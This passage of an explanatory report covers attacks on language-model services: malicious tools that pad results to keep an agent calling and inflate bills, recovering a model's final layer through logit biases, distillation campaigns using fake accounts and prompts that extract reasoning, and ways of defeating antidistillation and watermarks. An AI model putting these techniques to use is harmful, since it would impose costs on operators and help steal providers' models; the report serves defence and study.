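Liu and colleagues also simulated a server that handles one request at a time. When attacks made up 10% of the requests and answers could be up to 32,000 tokens long, the attacks took 64% of the computing time and halved the number of honest requests the server completed. But all the honest requests were simple factual questions. Judging by the average lengths above, the same attacks would have accounted for only about 15% of the tokens if the honest requests had been AIME problems. The attack therefore does the most damage to services whose normal questions are easy.

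### Agents that pay for the same text many times

An agent can run up a large bill without generating much text. The server resends the whole context after each tool call, so the customer pays for the first tool result again on every later call.

If each of T calls adds k tokens and resends all the earlier ones, the first call has k input tokens, the second has 2k, and the last has Tk. The total is

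k + 2k + … + Tk = kT(T + 1) ÷ 2

With k = 2,000 and T = 50, that comes to 2.55 million input tokens, compared with 100,000 if the agent resent nothing. At $2 per million tokens, the input costs $5.10 instead of 20 cents.

The total cost grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so doubling the task to 100 calls raises it to $20.20. In the 50-call task, the last 15 calls together cost slightly more than the first 35.

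Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula, because a tool's result is first billed with the next call. If P is the length of the initial prompt, their total is TP + kT(T − 1) ÷ 2. The two formulas agree when the initial prompt is also k tokens long.

The attacker in their study controls a remote tool that the victim's agent already uses, but has no access to the victim's account or computer. When the agent calls the tool, the tool returns a plausible but heavily padded result and a reason to call again, such as a note that more results are on the next page. Some versions of the attack start with small results and return larger ones later, while others send the agent from one tool to another. The agent may still be working on its owner's task, so a defence that looks only for hijacked instructions could miss the attack.

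Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions on six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral-Large and Llama-3.3-70B. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio is easy to misread because the first call was only a few tokens long and any agent that works for several turns resends its history. In honest sessions, the median ratio for each family ranged from 1 to 55.

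The 69 attack sessions with a listed price cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most. The nine honest sessions averaged 1.4 cents, and none cost more than 2.5 cents. These sums are small, but a company may run thousands of agent sessions a day.

These attacks do most of their damage by prolonging the agent's session. In a smaller test where every session made exactly four tool calls, attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as honest use. The simplest attack did not work on Llama-3.3-70B because the model's sessions ended within two turns, and its median input growth was slightly lower under that attack than in honest use.

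### What caching saves

Many providers use caching to reduce the cost of resending text. They keep the results of processing the start of a context and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. Zhang and colleagues give prices and measurements for two services. The table applies those prices to the input of the 50-call task above, which has 100,000 new tokens and 2.45 million repeated ones.

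| | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-OSS-120B on Groq |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million new input tokens | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Price per million cached input tokens | $0.015 | $0.075 |
| Input cost of the task with no caching | $0.38 | $0.38 |
| Input cost if the cache holds every repeated token | $0.05 | $0.20 |
| Share of input that came from the cache in tests | 57.9% | 2.0% |
| Saving in tests, on the whole bill | 50.2% | 0.9% |

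Perfect caching would cut the input cost by 86% at Mistral's prices and 48% at Groq's. The measured savings were smaller, and close to zero on Groq because the cache supplied so little of the input. An operator who budgets on the cached price may therefore get a bill several times larger than expected.

Even with caching, the number of repeated tokens grows with the square of the number of calls. With a perfect cache at Mistral's prices, repeated tokens still make up about 70% of the task's input cost. Caching also doesn't reduce the cost of output, which rises with long answers and long reasoning.

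The more direct remedy is to resend less. Zhang and colleagues compared agents that kept every old tool result in full, dropped old results, or replaced them with short summaries of the facts. On tasks designed to measure cost, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. On tasks that needed the earlier results, agents that dropped them succeeded 2 times out of 12 on each service, while agents with summaries succeeded 10 times on one and 11 on the other. Summaries seem better, at least where ordinary software can extract the facts without another model call.

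### The same loss without an attacker

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overspending, taken from public bug reports filed between 2023 and 2026 in 21 open-source projects. The causes are ordinary faults. For example, some agents repeatedly retried a failing step, while others kept adding to their context or handed work to too many sub-agents.

One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a fault in how the agent compacts its history to save space. The largest loss, also for a single user, was about $2,150. In another project, a model that observed an agent's work received up to 2 million tokens in one call. A call that size would cost $4 at the example price.

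The catalogue shows that these losses recur across independent projects, but not how common they are. Khan chose projects partly because they had reports of overspending, and companies that build closed products rarely publish their bugs. He also found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, which is unsurprising in a collection of complaints, since people seldom report a bill they avoided.

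The cause matters less to the person setting the controls than to an investigator. A padded tool result and a retry bug both make an agent send too many tokens, and a limit on tokens or spending stops both. A filter for malicious prompts would not have helped in any of the 63 cases in the catalogue.

### Limits on a single request

The simplest control is a limit on output tokens per request. Miao and colleagues compared such a limit with several other defences on a simulated service where 10% of requests were attacks, coming from 20 accounts and 5 internet addresses. They measured how many requests the server was handling at once, a sign of congestion.

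| Situation | Requests running at once |
|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 |
| Attack with no defence | 17.4 |
| Limit of 8,192 output tokens | 6.2 |
| Rate limits for each user | 16.4 |
| Blocking addresses, when the attacker uses only one | 7.4 |
| Blocking addresses, when the attacker switches between them | 19.3 |
| Detecting repetitive output | 9.1 |
| Using a second model to flag excessive reasoning | 6.2 |

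Rate limits barely helped because the attacker needed few requests and had many accounts to send them from. Blocking addresses is very unlikely to have made the attack worse, so the rise from 17.4 to 19.3 is probably noise. The small improvement from rate limits may be noise too.

Loop detection, which looks for repeated phrases in the output, cut the congestion by about half. It suits older attacks that make a model repeat itself, but a model can reason at great length without repeating many phrases. The second model did better, but it judged each chain of reasoning only after the server had generated it. The service then blocked an account for ten minutes only after three flags.

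The output limit was as effective as any other measure and much simpler. The honest traffic in this test was light, however, so the results do not show how many good answers the limit would cut off. The AIME results give some idea. On seven of the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested, the average answer to an AIME problem was longer than 8,192 tokens. A provider that set this limit for everyone would cut off answers for many of the customers who pay for a reasoning model because they have hard problems.

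An operator with a narrower purpose can set a much lower limit. The insurer's assistant normally answers in 400 tokens, so few customers would notice a limit of 2,000. With that limit, its usual request could cost at most 3.2 cents, twice the normal 1.6 cents.

The operator also has to check what the output limit covers. Khan warns that providers may bill for hidden reasoning that the limit does not restrict, and recommends using the provider's separate controls on reasoning as the main defence. Where one limit covers both reasoning and the answer, a model may use it all on reasoning and never reach an answer, and the operator still pays for the reasoning.

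### Budgets for a whole task

A limit on each request does little to stop an agent that makes hundreds of modest requests. Many agent frameworks offer a step limit, which developers sometimes treat as a spending limit. Khan gave several frameworks a task with a budget of about half a cent and found that step limits let the cost reach as much as 1,395% of the budget, because steps vary in cost.

Step limits also interrupt legitimate tasks. One setting that Zhang and colleagues tested limited an agent to five consecutive tool-using turns, and it interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks, which needed 8 to 12 steps. It interrupted none when they enforced the step limit only if the context was also growing unusually fast. The full set of defences, which also limited the context's size and growth and the total spending, still stopped all 41 attacks in a replay of earlier sessions. But replayed attacks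 cannot adapt to the defence, and an attacker who knows about the growth check can keep the growth slow. The limits on size and spending then have to stop the attack.

Spending limits track the right quantity, but it matters when they are checked. A program that adds up the cost after each call detects an overrun only once the money is spent, so one expensive call can exceed the budget. Khan's system reserves the highest likely cost before each call and blocks the call if the budget cannot cover it. It never exceeded its budget in the live tests. However, the standard version reserves four to six times the actual cost, and with a budget of half a cent it could not start at all on one model.

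Agents can also overspend when they work in parallel. Suppose an agent has $1 left and starts five sub-agents, each of which checks the balance before any of them has spent anything. Each check returns $1, so together they can spend $5. When Khan reproduced this mistake, the agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. When each sub-agent had to reserve its share before the next could check the balance, no runs exceeded the budget.

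The remaining difficulty is choosing the size of the budget. On 24 legitimate tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared a fixed budget of 10 cents with one that began at 10 cents and rose to 13 and then 16 cents as the agent passed milestones that the host software could verify. Agents completed 13 tasks with the fixed budget, at an average cost of 9.9 cents, and 22 with the rising one, at an average cost of 11.3 cents.

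The rising budget may have let more honest tasks finish only because it was larger. The experiment did not test a fixed budget of 16 cents, which might have done as well. Milestones would help mainly against an attacker, who could spend only the first 10 cents unless the agent made genuine progress. They also require steps that software can check, which are easier to define for a data-processing job than for open-ended research.

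Caching also complicated the result. With the fixed budget, agents completed 4 of 12 tasks when they went first and 9 of 12 when they went second, after the other run may have filled the cache. The same task can therefore fit within a budget in one run and exceed it in the next, so an operator who sets a budget from past bills should allow for runs that get nothing from the cache.

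## Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to recover its parameters or reproduce its abilities. This is possible because every answer carries some information about the model.

A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone who recovered them all would have a copy of the model. A rival can also reproduce a model's abilities, such as fixing bugs or solving equations, in another model with entirely different parameters. Researchers have recovered all the parameters of small models, but those of only one layer of a commercial language model. Copying abilities is much easier, and American developers accuse their Chinese rivals of collecting well over 100 million answers to do it.

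### Solving for a small model's parameters

For a simple model, recovering the parameters takes only school algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this with logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a lender uses one to predict whether an applicant will default. The model takes d features of the applicant, such as income and debt, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant β, and turns the total into a probability p:

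p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β))

Rearranging gives

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

An attacker who chooses the features and sees the probability knows everything in this equation except the d weights and β. Each answer gives one linear equation in these unknowns, so d + 1 independent questions are enough to solve for them.

A model with two features takes three questions. If the attacker sets both features to 0 and the model returns 11.9%, the left side is about −2, so β = −2. If setting only the first feature to 1 returns 26.9%, the left side is −1, so the first weight is 1. If setting only the second to 1 returns 4.7%, the left side is −3, so the second weight is −1. The attacker can now calculate the model's answer to any future question without paying the lender.

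Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on models they had trained in their own accounts at two commercial services, Amazon and BigML. On Amazon, they copied one logistic regression with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries. The second attack would have cost 74 cents at Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per 1,000 queries. On BigML, they copied two decision trees by searching instead of solving equations, and the harder one took 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

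The obvious defence, returning only "yes" or "no" without the probability, makes copying harder but does not prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, using up to 100 times as many queries. Even a hundredfold increase would raise the cost of a 74-cent attack to only $74.

### One layer of a language model

A language model is far too large and complicated to solve in this way, but its last step is simple. By then the model has reduced the context to a hidden vector g, a list of h numbers. It multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

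z = Wg

The result z contains a logit, or raw score, for each token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials.

The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector h has entries. In the LLaMA models, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and h has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. All 32,000 logits are therefore computed from a few thousand numbers, so they cannot vary independently. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used this fact at about the same time to measure the hidden size of commercial models.

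A toy model with five tokens and two hidden dimensions shows how this works. The table gives its logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, g = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, g = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, g = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The attacker sees the logits but not W or g. From tokens A and B, the attacker can work out that the third column is twice the first plus the second. The same rule predicts 10, 5 and 10 for tokens C, D and E, all correctly. This would be very unlikely if the five logits could vary freely. Any further prompt will also give a combination of the first two columns. The answers therefore span only two dimensions, and the attacker learns that h = 2.

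The first two columns also give the attacker W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, G, whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. Further prompts cannot reveal G, because a model that used WG in place of W, with its hidden vectors adjusted to compensate, would give exactly the same answers.

Computers round numbers, so the columns never line up perfectly in a real model. Attackers therefore collect more than h answers and use singular value decomposition, a calculation that ranks independent directions by how much the answers vary along each. The variation drops sharply after the first h directions. For five of six open models, Carlini and colleagues estimated the hidden size to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of the published 768, and found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

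Commercial endpoints did not return logits, but OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, which developers use to encourage or forbid particular words. An attacker could add a large bias B to four tokens at once, enough to push them into the top five alongside the model's usual favourite, R. For each of the four,

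z_i − z_R = log p_i − log p_R − B

This gives every logit relative to the favourite's, four per query. The favourite can differ between prompts, so the attacker then picks one token, such as A, and subtracts its logit from every logit in the same column. Using the same token for every prompt preserves the pattern. In the toy model, the third column is still twice the first plus the second.

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to try this on five of its models.

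| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the last two. Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo. They said anyone could obtain this estimate for under $1,000.

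The hidden size helps estimate how large a model is, but a single layer is only a small part of a working copy. In the smallest LLaMA model, the last layer holds about 131 million of the 7 billion parameters, or roughly 2%. The earlier layers are not linear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover them.

### What providers removed and what still leaks

OpenAI and Google both changed their endpoints after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Stopping users from combining log probabilities with biases makes the attack take more queries but does not prevent it. With biases alone, an attacker can raise one token's bias until that token just overtakes the most likely one, and the bias needed equals the gap between their logits. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the attack that used both log probabilities and biases.

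Providers have since added more restrictions. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) notes that by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major provider still giving out log probabilities, and only for a handful of models. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), the major models no longer accept the queries that Carlini and colleagues used. The same paper proposes making small changes to the logits to conceal the model's hidden size from anyone who finds another method of attack.

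These changes have a downside for honest developers, some of whom used biases to keep answers in a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggest a list of forbidden words as a substitute, but it can only partly replace biases for this purpose. Finlayson and colleagues would rather keep the probabilities available, because the pattern in a model's outputs works as a signature that customers can use to check whether a provider has swapped or updated the model without telling them.

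If an endpoint still offers biases, the chosen token alone can reveal more than Carlini and colleagues recovered. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. The earlier attacks therefore could not recover the logits' absolute level. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovers it from rounding errors. In the common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two, so rounding is coarser from 32 upwards than just below it. Two tokens with logits of 30 and 28 have the same probabilities as two with logits of 29.875 and 27.875. With the right biases, the first two both round to 32 and tie. The same biases leave the other two just below 32, where they do not tie, so the model chooses a different token in each case.

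Chen and Gong can recover a pair of logits exactly with at most 52 queries. They also rebuilt the last layer of a small model, a 512 × 64 matrix, using only the tokens the model chose, up to the same unknown G. The attack requires an endpoint that always picks the highest-scoring token and computes the same logits each time, which busy commercial services may not do. A simple change to the software, subtracting the highest logit from all the others before adding any bias, stopped the leak in their tests, and the model still chose the same tokens.

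### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". It doesn't require probabilities or biases. To train their own student, an attacker first needs prompts that exercise the desired ability, such as thousands of programming problems. The attacker sends them to a stronger teacher model, saves the answers, and discards the bad ones. Filtering programming answers can be as simple as running the code to see whether it works.

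The attacker then trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. If x is the prompt, y₁ to y_n are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability that the student gives to each, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

loss = −[ln q(y₁ | x) + ln q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln q(y_n | x, y₁, …, y_n−1)]

A token that the student gives a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises that probability to 50%, the token adds 0.7. Over many answers, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written, including on problems that neither has seen.

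Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, are especially useful for copying a model. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, from which the student model learns almost nothing about how to solve the problem. A 2,000-token trace gives the student 2,000 predictions to learn from and shows how the teacher model broke the problem down.

The teacher can also act as a judge. The student writes several answers to a problem, the teacher grades them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers that get high grades. The attacker collects the teacher's judgement without needing the teacher to solve the problem.

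AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Google sells distillation as a cloud service. Distillation becomes model extraction when the teacher model's owner has forbidden it.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of copying a model through its answers. They used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the teacher and a model with 8 billion as the student, and allowed each attack 1,000 queries. Plain training on the teacher's answers produced a student that averaged 61.1% across six tests, while the most elaborate methods averaged 57.4% and 55.8%. These scores can be used to compare the attacks, but they do not show how much the student gained from any of them.

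A student model can also acquire abilities without copying its teacher's writing style. One method kept only the final answers, without the wording around them. A student trained this way scored 61.05% on the tests, but its writing was by far the least similar to the teacher's. An investigator looking for the teacher's style could therefore miss a successful copy.

### The accusations of February 2026

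Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publicly reported attempts to copy their models within a two-week period. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The prompts covered a wide range of tasks, and Google thinks the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. Google did not name a culprit, but said such attempts came from companies and researchers around the world.

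OpenAI named DeepSeek in a letter of 12 February to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models and got around its restrictions through disguised third-party routers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes another passage, in which OpenAI says Chinese companies now combine extracting reasoning with generating synthetic data, cleaning it on a large scale and training on preferences between answers.

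Anthropic published the most detailed report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. The company accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges and concentrated on coding and tool use. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on a wider range of tasks that included computer vision. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, or 1% of the total, but it used some to have Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and others to have it grade answers.

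Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that other firms had sometimes seen the same actors on their own systems. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. The Moonshot metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at the company. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. It also saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

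Shared payment methods show that accounts belong together, but not who runs them. Metadata that leads to named employees would be hard to explain innocently. The rapid switch to a new model is weaker evidence, because customers of an ordinary reseller might also want the latest model. Anthropic did not publish the metadata, so outsiders cannot check how good the matches are. The company also has an interest in the result, because it supports American export controls on AI chips and argues that these campaigns strengthen the case for them.

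The three accused companies have said very little, and none had answered requests for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

### Larger campaigns and borrowed customers

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used about 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* dates the campaign from 22 April to 5 June. On 10 September, Anthropic published much larger figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table compares Anthropic's two public statements. Most of the later figures come from unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

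| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
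| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping dates, so adding them together could count some exchanges twice. They also imply very different levels of use per account. The June figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports just over 3,500 accounts in the September case, which works out at about 43,000 exchanges each, or 470 a day. A busy coding agent can make that many requests, so a per-account limit that would have stopped Alibaba would also have stopped some honest programmers.

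*Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (Exame, 2026) reports that the 3,500 accounts shared a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning. A shared prompt is good evidence of a coordinated effort, but varying the wording is easy, and a more careful distiller would do it.

Writing millions of good prompts is expensive, but Moonshot and DeepSeek had found a free source of realistic ones in their paying customers' requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from its Kimi customers to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's. In ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The practice also sent customers' private text to a company they had not chosen to deal with. According to unwire.hk, that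 text included working login details for a body connected to Russia's defence ministry.

According to Anthropic, SenseTime did not need to query Claude because it bought logs of other people's conversations from a data supplier. Account limits and prompt filters at the endpoint cannot stop logs from being sold afterwards.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to CNA's request for comment. After American agencies made similar accusations, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called them groundless and an attempt to stigmatise China. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that China promised countermeasures if the United States used the accusations to hold back Chinese AI.

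### How much copying contributes to rival models

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes the strongest claim. It accuses StepFun and five companies that Anthropic had also named or was about to name. It calls distillation the "core" of all six companies' AI development, not just a supplement to their own work.

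The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is weak evidence, because a company can send many requests and gain little from them. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues raised the number of queries from 100 to 10,000, students trained by plain distillation stayed about equally capable, and those trained by two other methods got worse. A real laboratory may do better, since it can collect millions of answers and choose its prompts carefully. The student in those tests was also already a capable model, so it may have had little left to learn from its teacher.

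Some details in the agencies' advisory are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. Later versions of V3 might fit that release date, but the advisory does not distinguish between versions. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on. The advisory also says Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's September account includes only one distillation case involving a model of that class, and unwire.hk's summary links Fable to Z.ai. The advisory and Anthropic's account could both be true, since Anthropic published only selected cases.

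There are good reasons to think the copying helps. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained on the answers of strong reasoning models can do well on maths and coding benchmarks for a fraction of the usual training cost. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had cost 1.6 cents, like the insurance customer's question, the bill would have been $2.4 million. If each had produced 10,000 tokens of reasoning at the earlier example price, it would have been about $15 million. Both sums are small compared with the billions that American laboratories spend on training. A company is also unlikely to run such a campaign by accident, or to keep it up for months if it got nothing back.

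The size of the benefit is still unknown. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not quantify them precisely. Measuring them properly would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could do. The agencies have a stronger case when they object to DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, which leaves out whatever the company spent on acquiring data. That omission does not, however, show that DeepSeek relied mainly on distillation.

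### Hiding the reasoning

Because a student model learns so much from reasoning traces, the natural defence is to withhold them. OpenAI shows only summaries of the reasoning in its o-series models, and Anthropic and Google also summarise reasoning. Honest users can then no longer see where a model went wrong, which matters most to developers debugging long agent tasks.

Attackers have responded by trying to get models to write out their reasoning in their visible answers, as in DeepSeek's prompts, Alibaba's fixed prompt and the campaign against Gemini. Claude may not reproduce its original reasoning when asked to reconstruct it, but a student model can learn from any good explanation. A provider could train its model to refuse such requests, but the model would then also refuse some pupils who ask for a worked solution.

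Anthropic now looks for this kind of request in its traffic. It has also tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters imitate most often. Both measures depend on telling distillers from customers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three detectors that examine only the queries, and two of them recognised an attack that built its questions from templates and follow-ups. Queries drawn from an ordinary pool of questions looked almost the same as honest traffic. Questions relayed from real customers, as Moonshot allegedly did, would presumably be even harder to detect.

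### Spoiling the answers

Another approach is to alter the answers so that they remain useful to read but are bad to train on. In antidistillation sampling, the teacher shifts its choice of each token towards ones that would make a student worse, using a small stand-in student to estimate the damage. A larger shift harms the real student more but also makes the teacher less accurate for everyone.

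In the original tests, in settings where the teacher still got at least 70% of grade-school maths problems right, a 20% fall in the teacher's accuracy came with a fall of about 40% in the student's. These results may overstate the protection, because the attacker asked each question only once and trained on whatever answer came back.

Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly more careful attacker. The altered answers often contained repeated passages, and deleting these before training raised the student above its untrained level at every setting in that range. An attacker who could query each problem twice, asking again when the first answer was wrong, recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the three mildest of the five settings. Some endpoints also let customers write the beginning of the model's answer. Supplying a single ordinary word there added about 5 percentage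 points more, and with enough queries the defence had almost no effect at any of the five settings. Anthropic has removed that feature from recent Claude models.

Libon and colleagues' strongest objection is that the defence makes honest customers send more queries, because they have to ask again when they get wrong answers. An attacker can then send just as many without standing out. They estimated how many queries an honest user would need at each setting and found that, at the stronger settings, the same number let the attacker recover almost everything. The defence therefore makes the provider's product worse while barely slowing a distiller who is prepared to retry.

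Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that the method's effectiveness also depends on the attack. It weakened the student model that learned from template questions but did almost nothing against plain distillation. Rewriting the teacher's reasoning had a more consistent but modest effect.

The three American agencies recommend a narrower version, in which providers subtly alter answers only for suspected distillers. This spares most customers, but those wrongly suspected get worse answers and no explanation. Google says it already has defences that can degrade a student model's performance, but gives no measurements. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic at first hid the safeguards against distillation in Claude Fable 5, then made them visible after developers protested. Secrecy makes such a defence harder to evade, but customers then cannot tell whether the provider has deliberately worsened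 an answer.

### Marking the answers

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, such as a slight preference for certain words. If a student model learns the pattern from its teacher, the teacher's owner can later test the student for it. The test could supply evidence that an outsider can check, which the accusations of 2026 mostly lack, but it would not prevent copying.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 queries to a Qwen model to test three watermarks meant to carry over into a student model trained on its answers. One often left no detectable signal in the student. Another sometimes gave students trained on marked text a lower score than students trained on clean text, when the score should have been higher. The third worked clearly against only one attack. The watermarks hardly changed what the students could do, so they at least do little harm to honest users.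 They might also survive better in a campaign of millions of exchanges, where the student is trained on the pattern far more often.

Attackers can try to remove a watermark by rewording the answers before training on them. For the watermark where this helped most, translating the answers into French and back weakened the signal but cut the student's accuracy from 58% to 49%. Machine paraphrasing lowered accuracy by only 2 points but removed less of the signal. Both methods made the student much less like its teacher. An attacker would accept these losses only to escape a watermark that worked, and so far few watermarks work.

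The same team tested a way to detect copying without a watermark, by asking a suspect model diagnostic questions and checking whether it answers like the supposed teacher. The method did not consistently rank real copies above unrelated models, so a provider that relied on it could accuse an innocent competitor.

### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Google calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft. On this view, a competitor who copies a model's abilities benefits from an enormous investment without paying for it. Just Security adds that laboratories recover their spending through subscriptions and API fees, so their business depends on keeping those abilities proprietary.

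The legal difficulty is identifying what the distiller stole. The provider still has its model, and the distiller has only answers that the provider agreed to sell to an account holder. A Just Security article that calls for US government sanctions concedes that it is a novel question whether answers collected in bulk count as trade secrets. It suggests that a charge of unauthorised access under American computer-fraud law may fit better, since the accused companies used false credentials to get past restrictions. But that charge would depend on the fake accounts, so it would not cover a company that signed up under its own name and then trained on the answers it bought.

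Such a company would still break its contract, because the providers' terms forbid using answers to train rivals. Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove, but probably deters companies the least. A provider can close the accounts and, in principle, sue, but a Chinese company that used fake accounts has little to lose. A contract also binds only those who agree to it. If SenseTime bought its conversation logs from a supplier, as Anthropic says, the supplier may have broken Claude's terms, but SenseTime never accepted them.

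One argument for calling it ordinary competition is based on the accusers' own conduct. Computer Weekly points out that the same American firms are widely accused of training their models on other people's work without permission. A writer whose books were used to train Claude or ChatGPT could fairly ask why that counts as innovation if training on the model's text is theft. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own. However, Moonshot publishes that model's parameters for others to use, so nobody needed a fake account to access it.

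Lichtenberg (2026) describes the dispute as one over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The hypocrisy argument is a good answer to the claim that learning from someone else's output is always theft. It is a poor defence of using 24,000 fake accounts, or of passing customers' private conversations to a competitor without telling them, because both would be wrong even if the answers had been useless for training.

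Anthropic and the US government also argue, apart from any question of ownership, that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Dangerous abilities could then spread without them, especially if the company that distilled the model publishes it. If so, that would be a reason to restrict distillation even by someone who paid full price and broke no contract. Existing law was not written to deal with this risk. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, has urged Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service. That would let AI companies decide, through their own terms, which uses of their models' answers are criminal.

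## Training data repeated in answers

A model's answers can contain pieces of the text its developer trained it on. Memorisation means that the model's parameters store training text in a way that lets the model reproduce it. The text may be a famous novel or a private individual's phone number. Memorised details can appear in an answer even if they are not in the context.

### Why models memorise

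A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. General patterns such as grammar are enough to predict most text well. But no pattern predicts the last four digits of a stranger's phone number, so the model can reliably get them right only by storing them.

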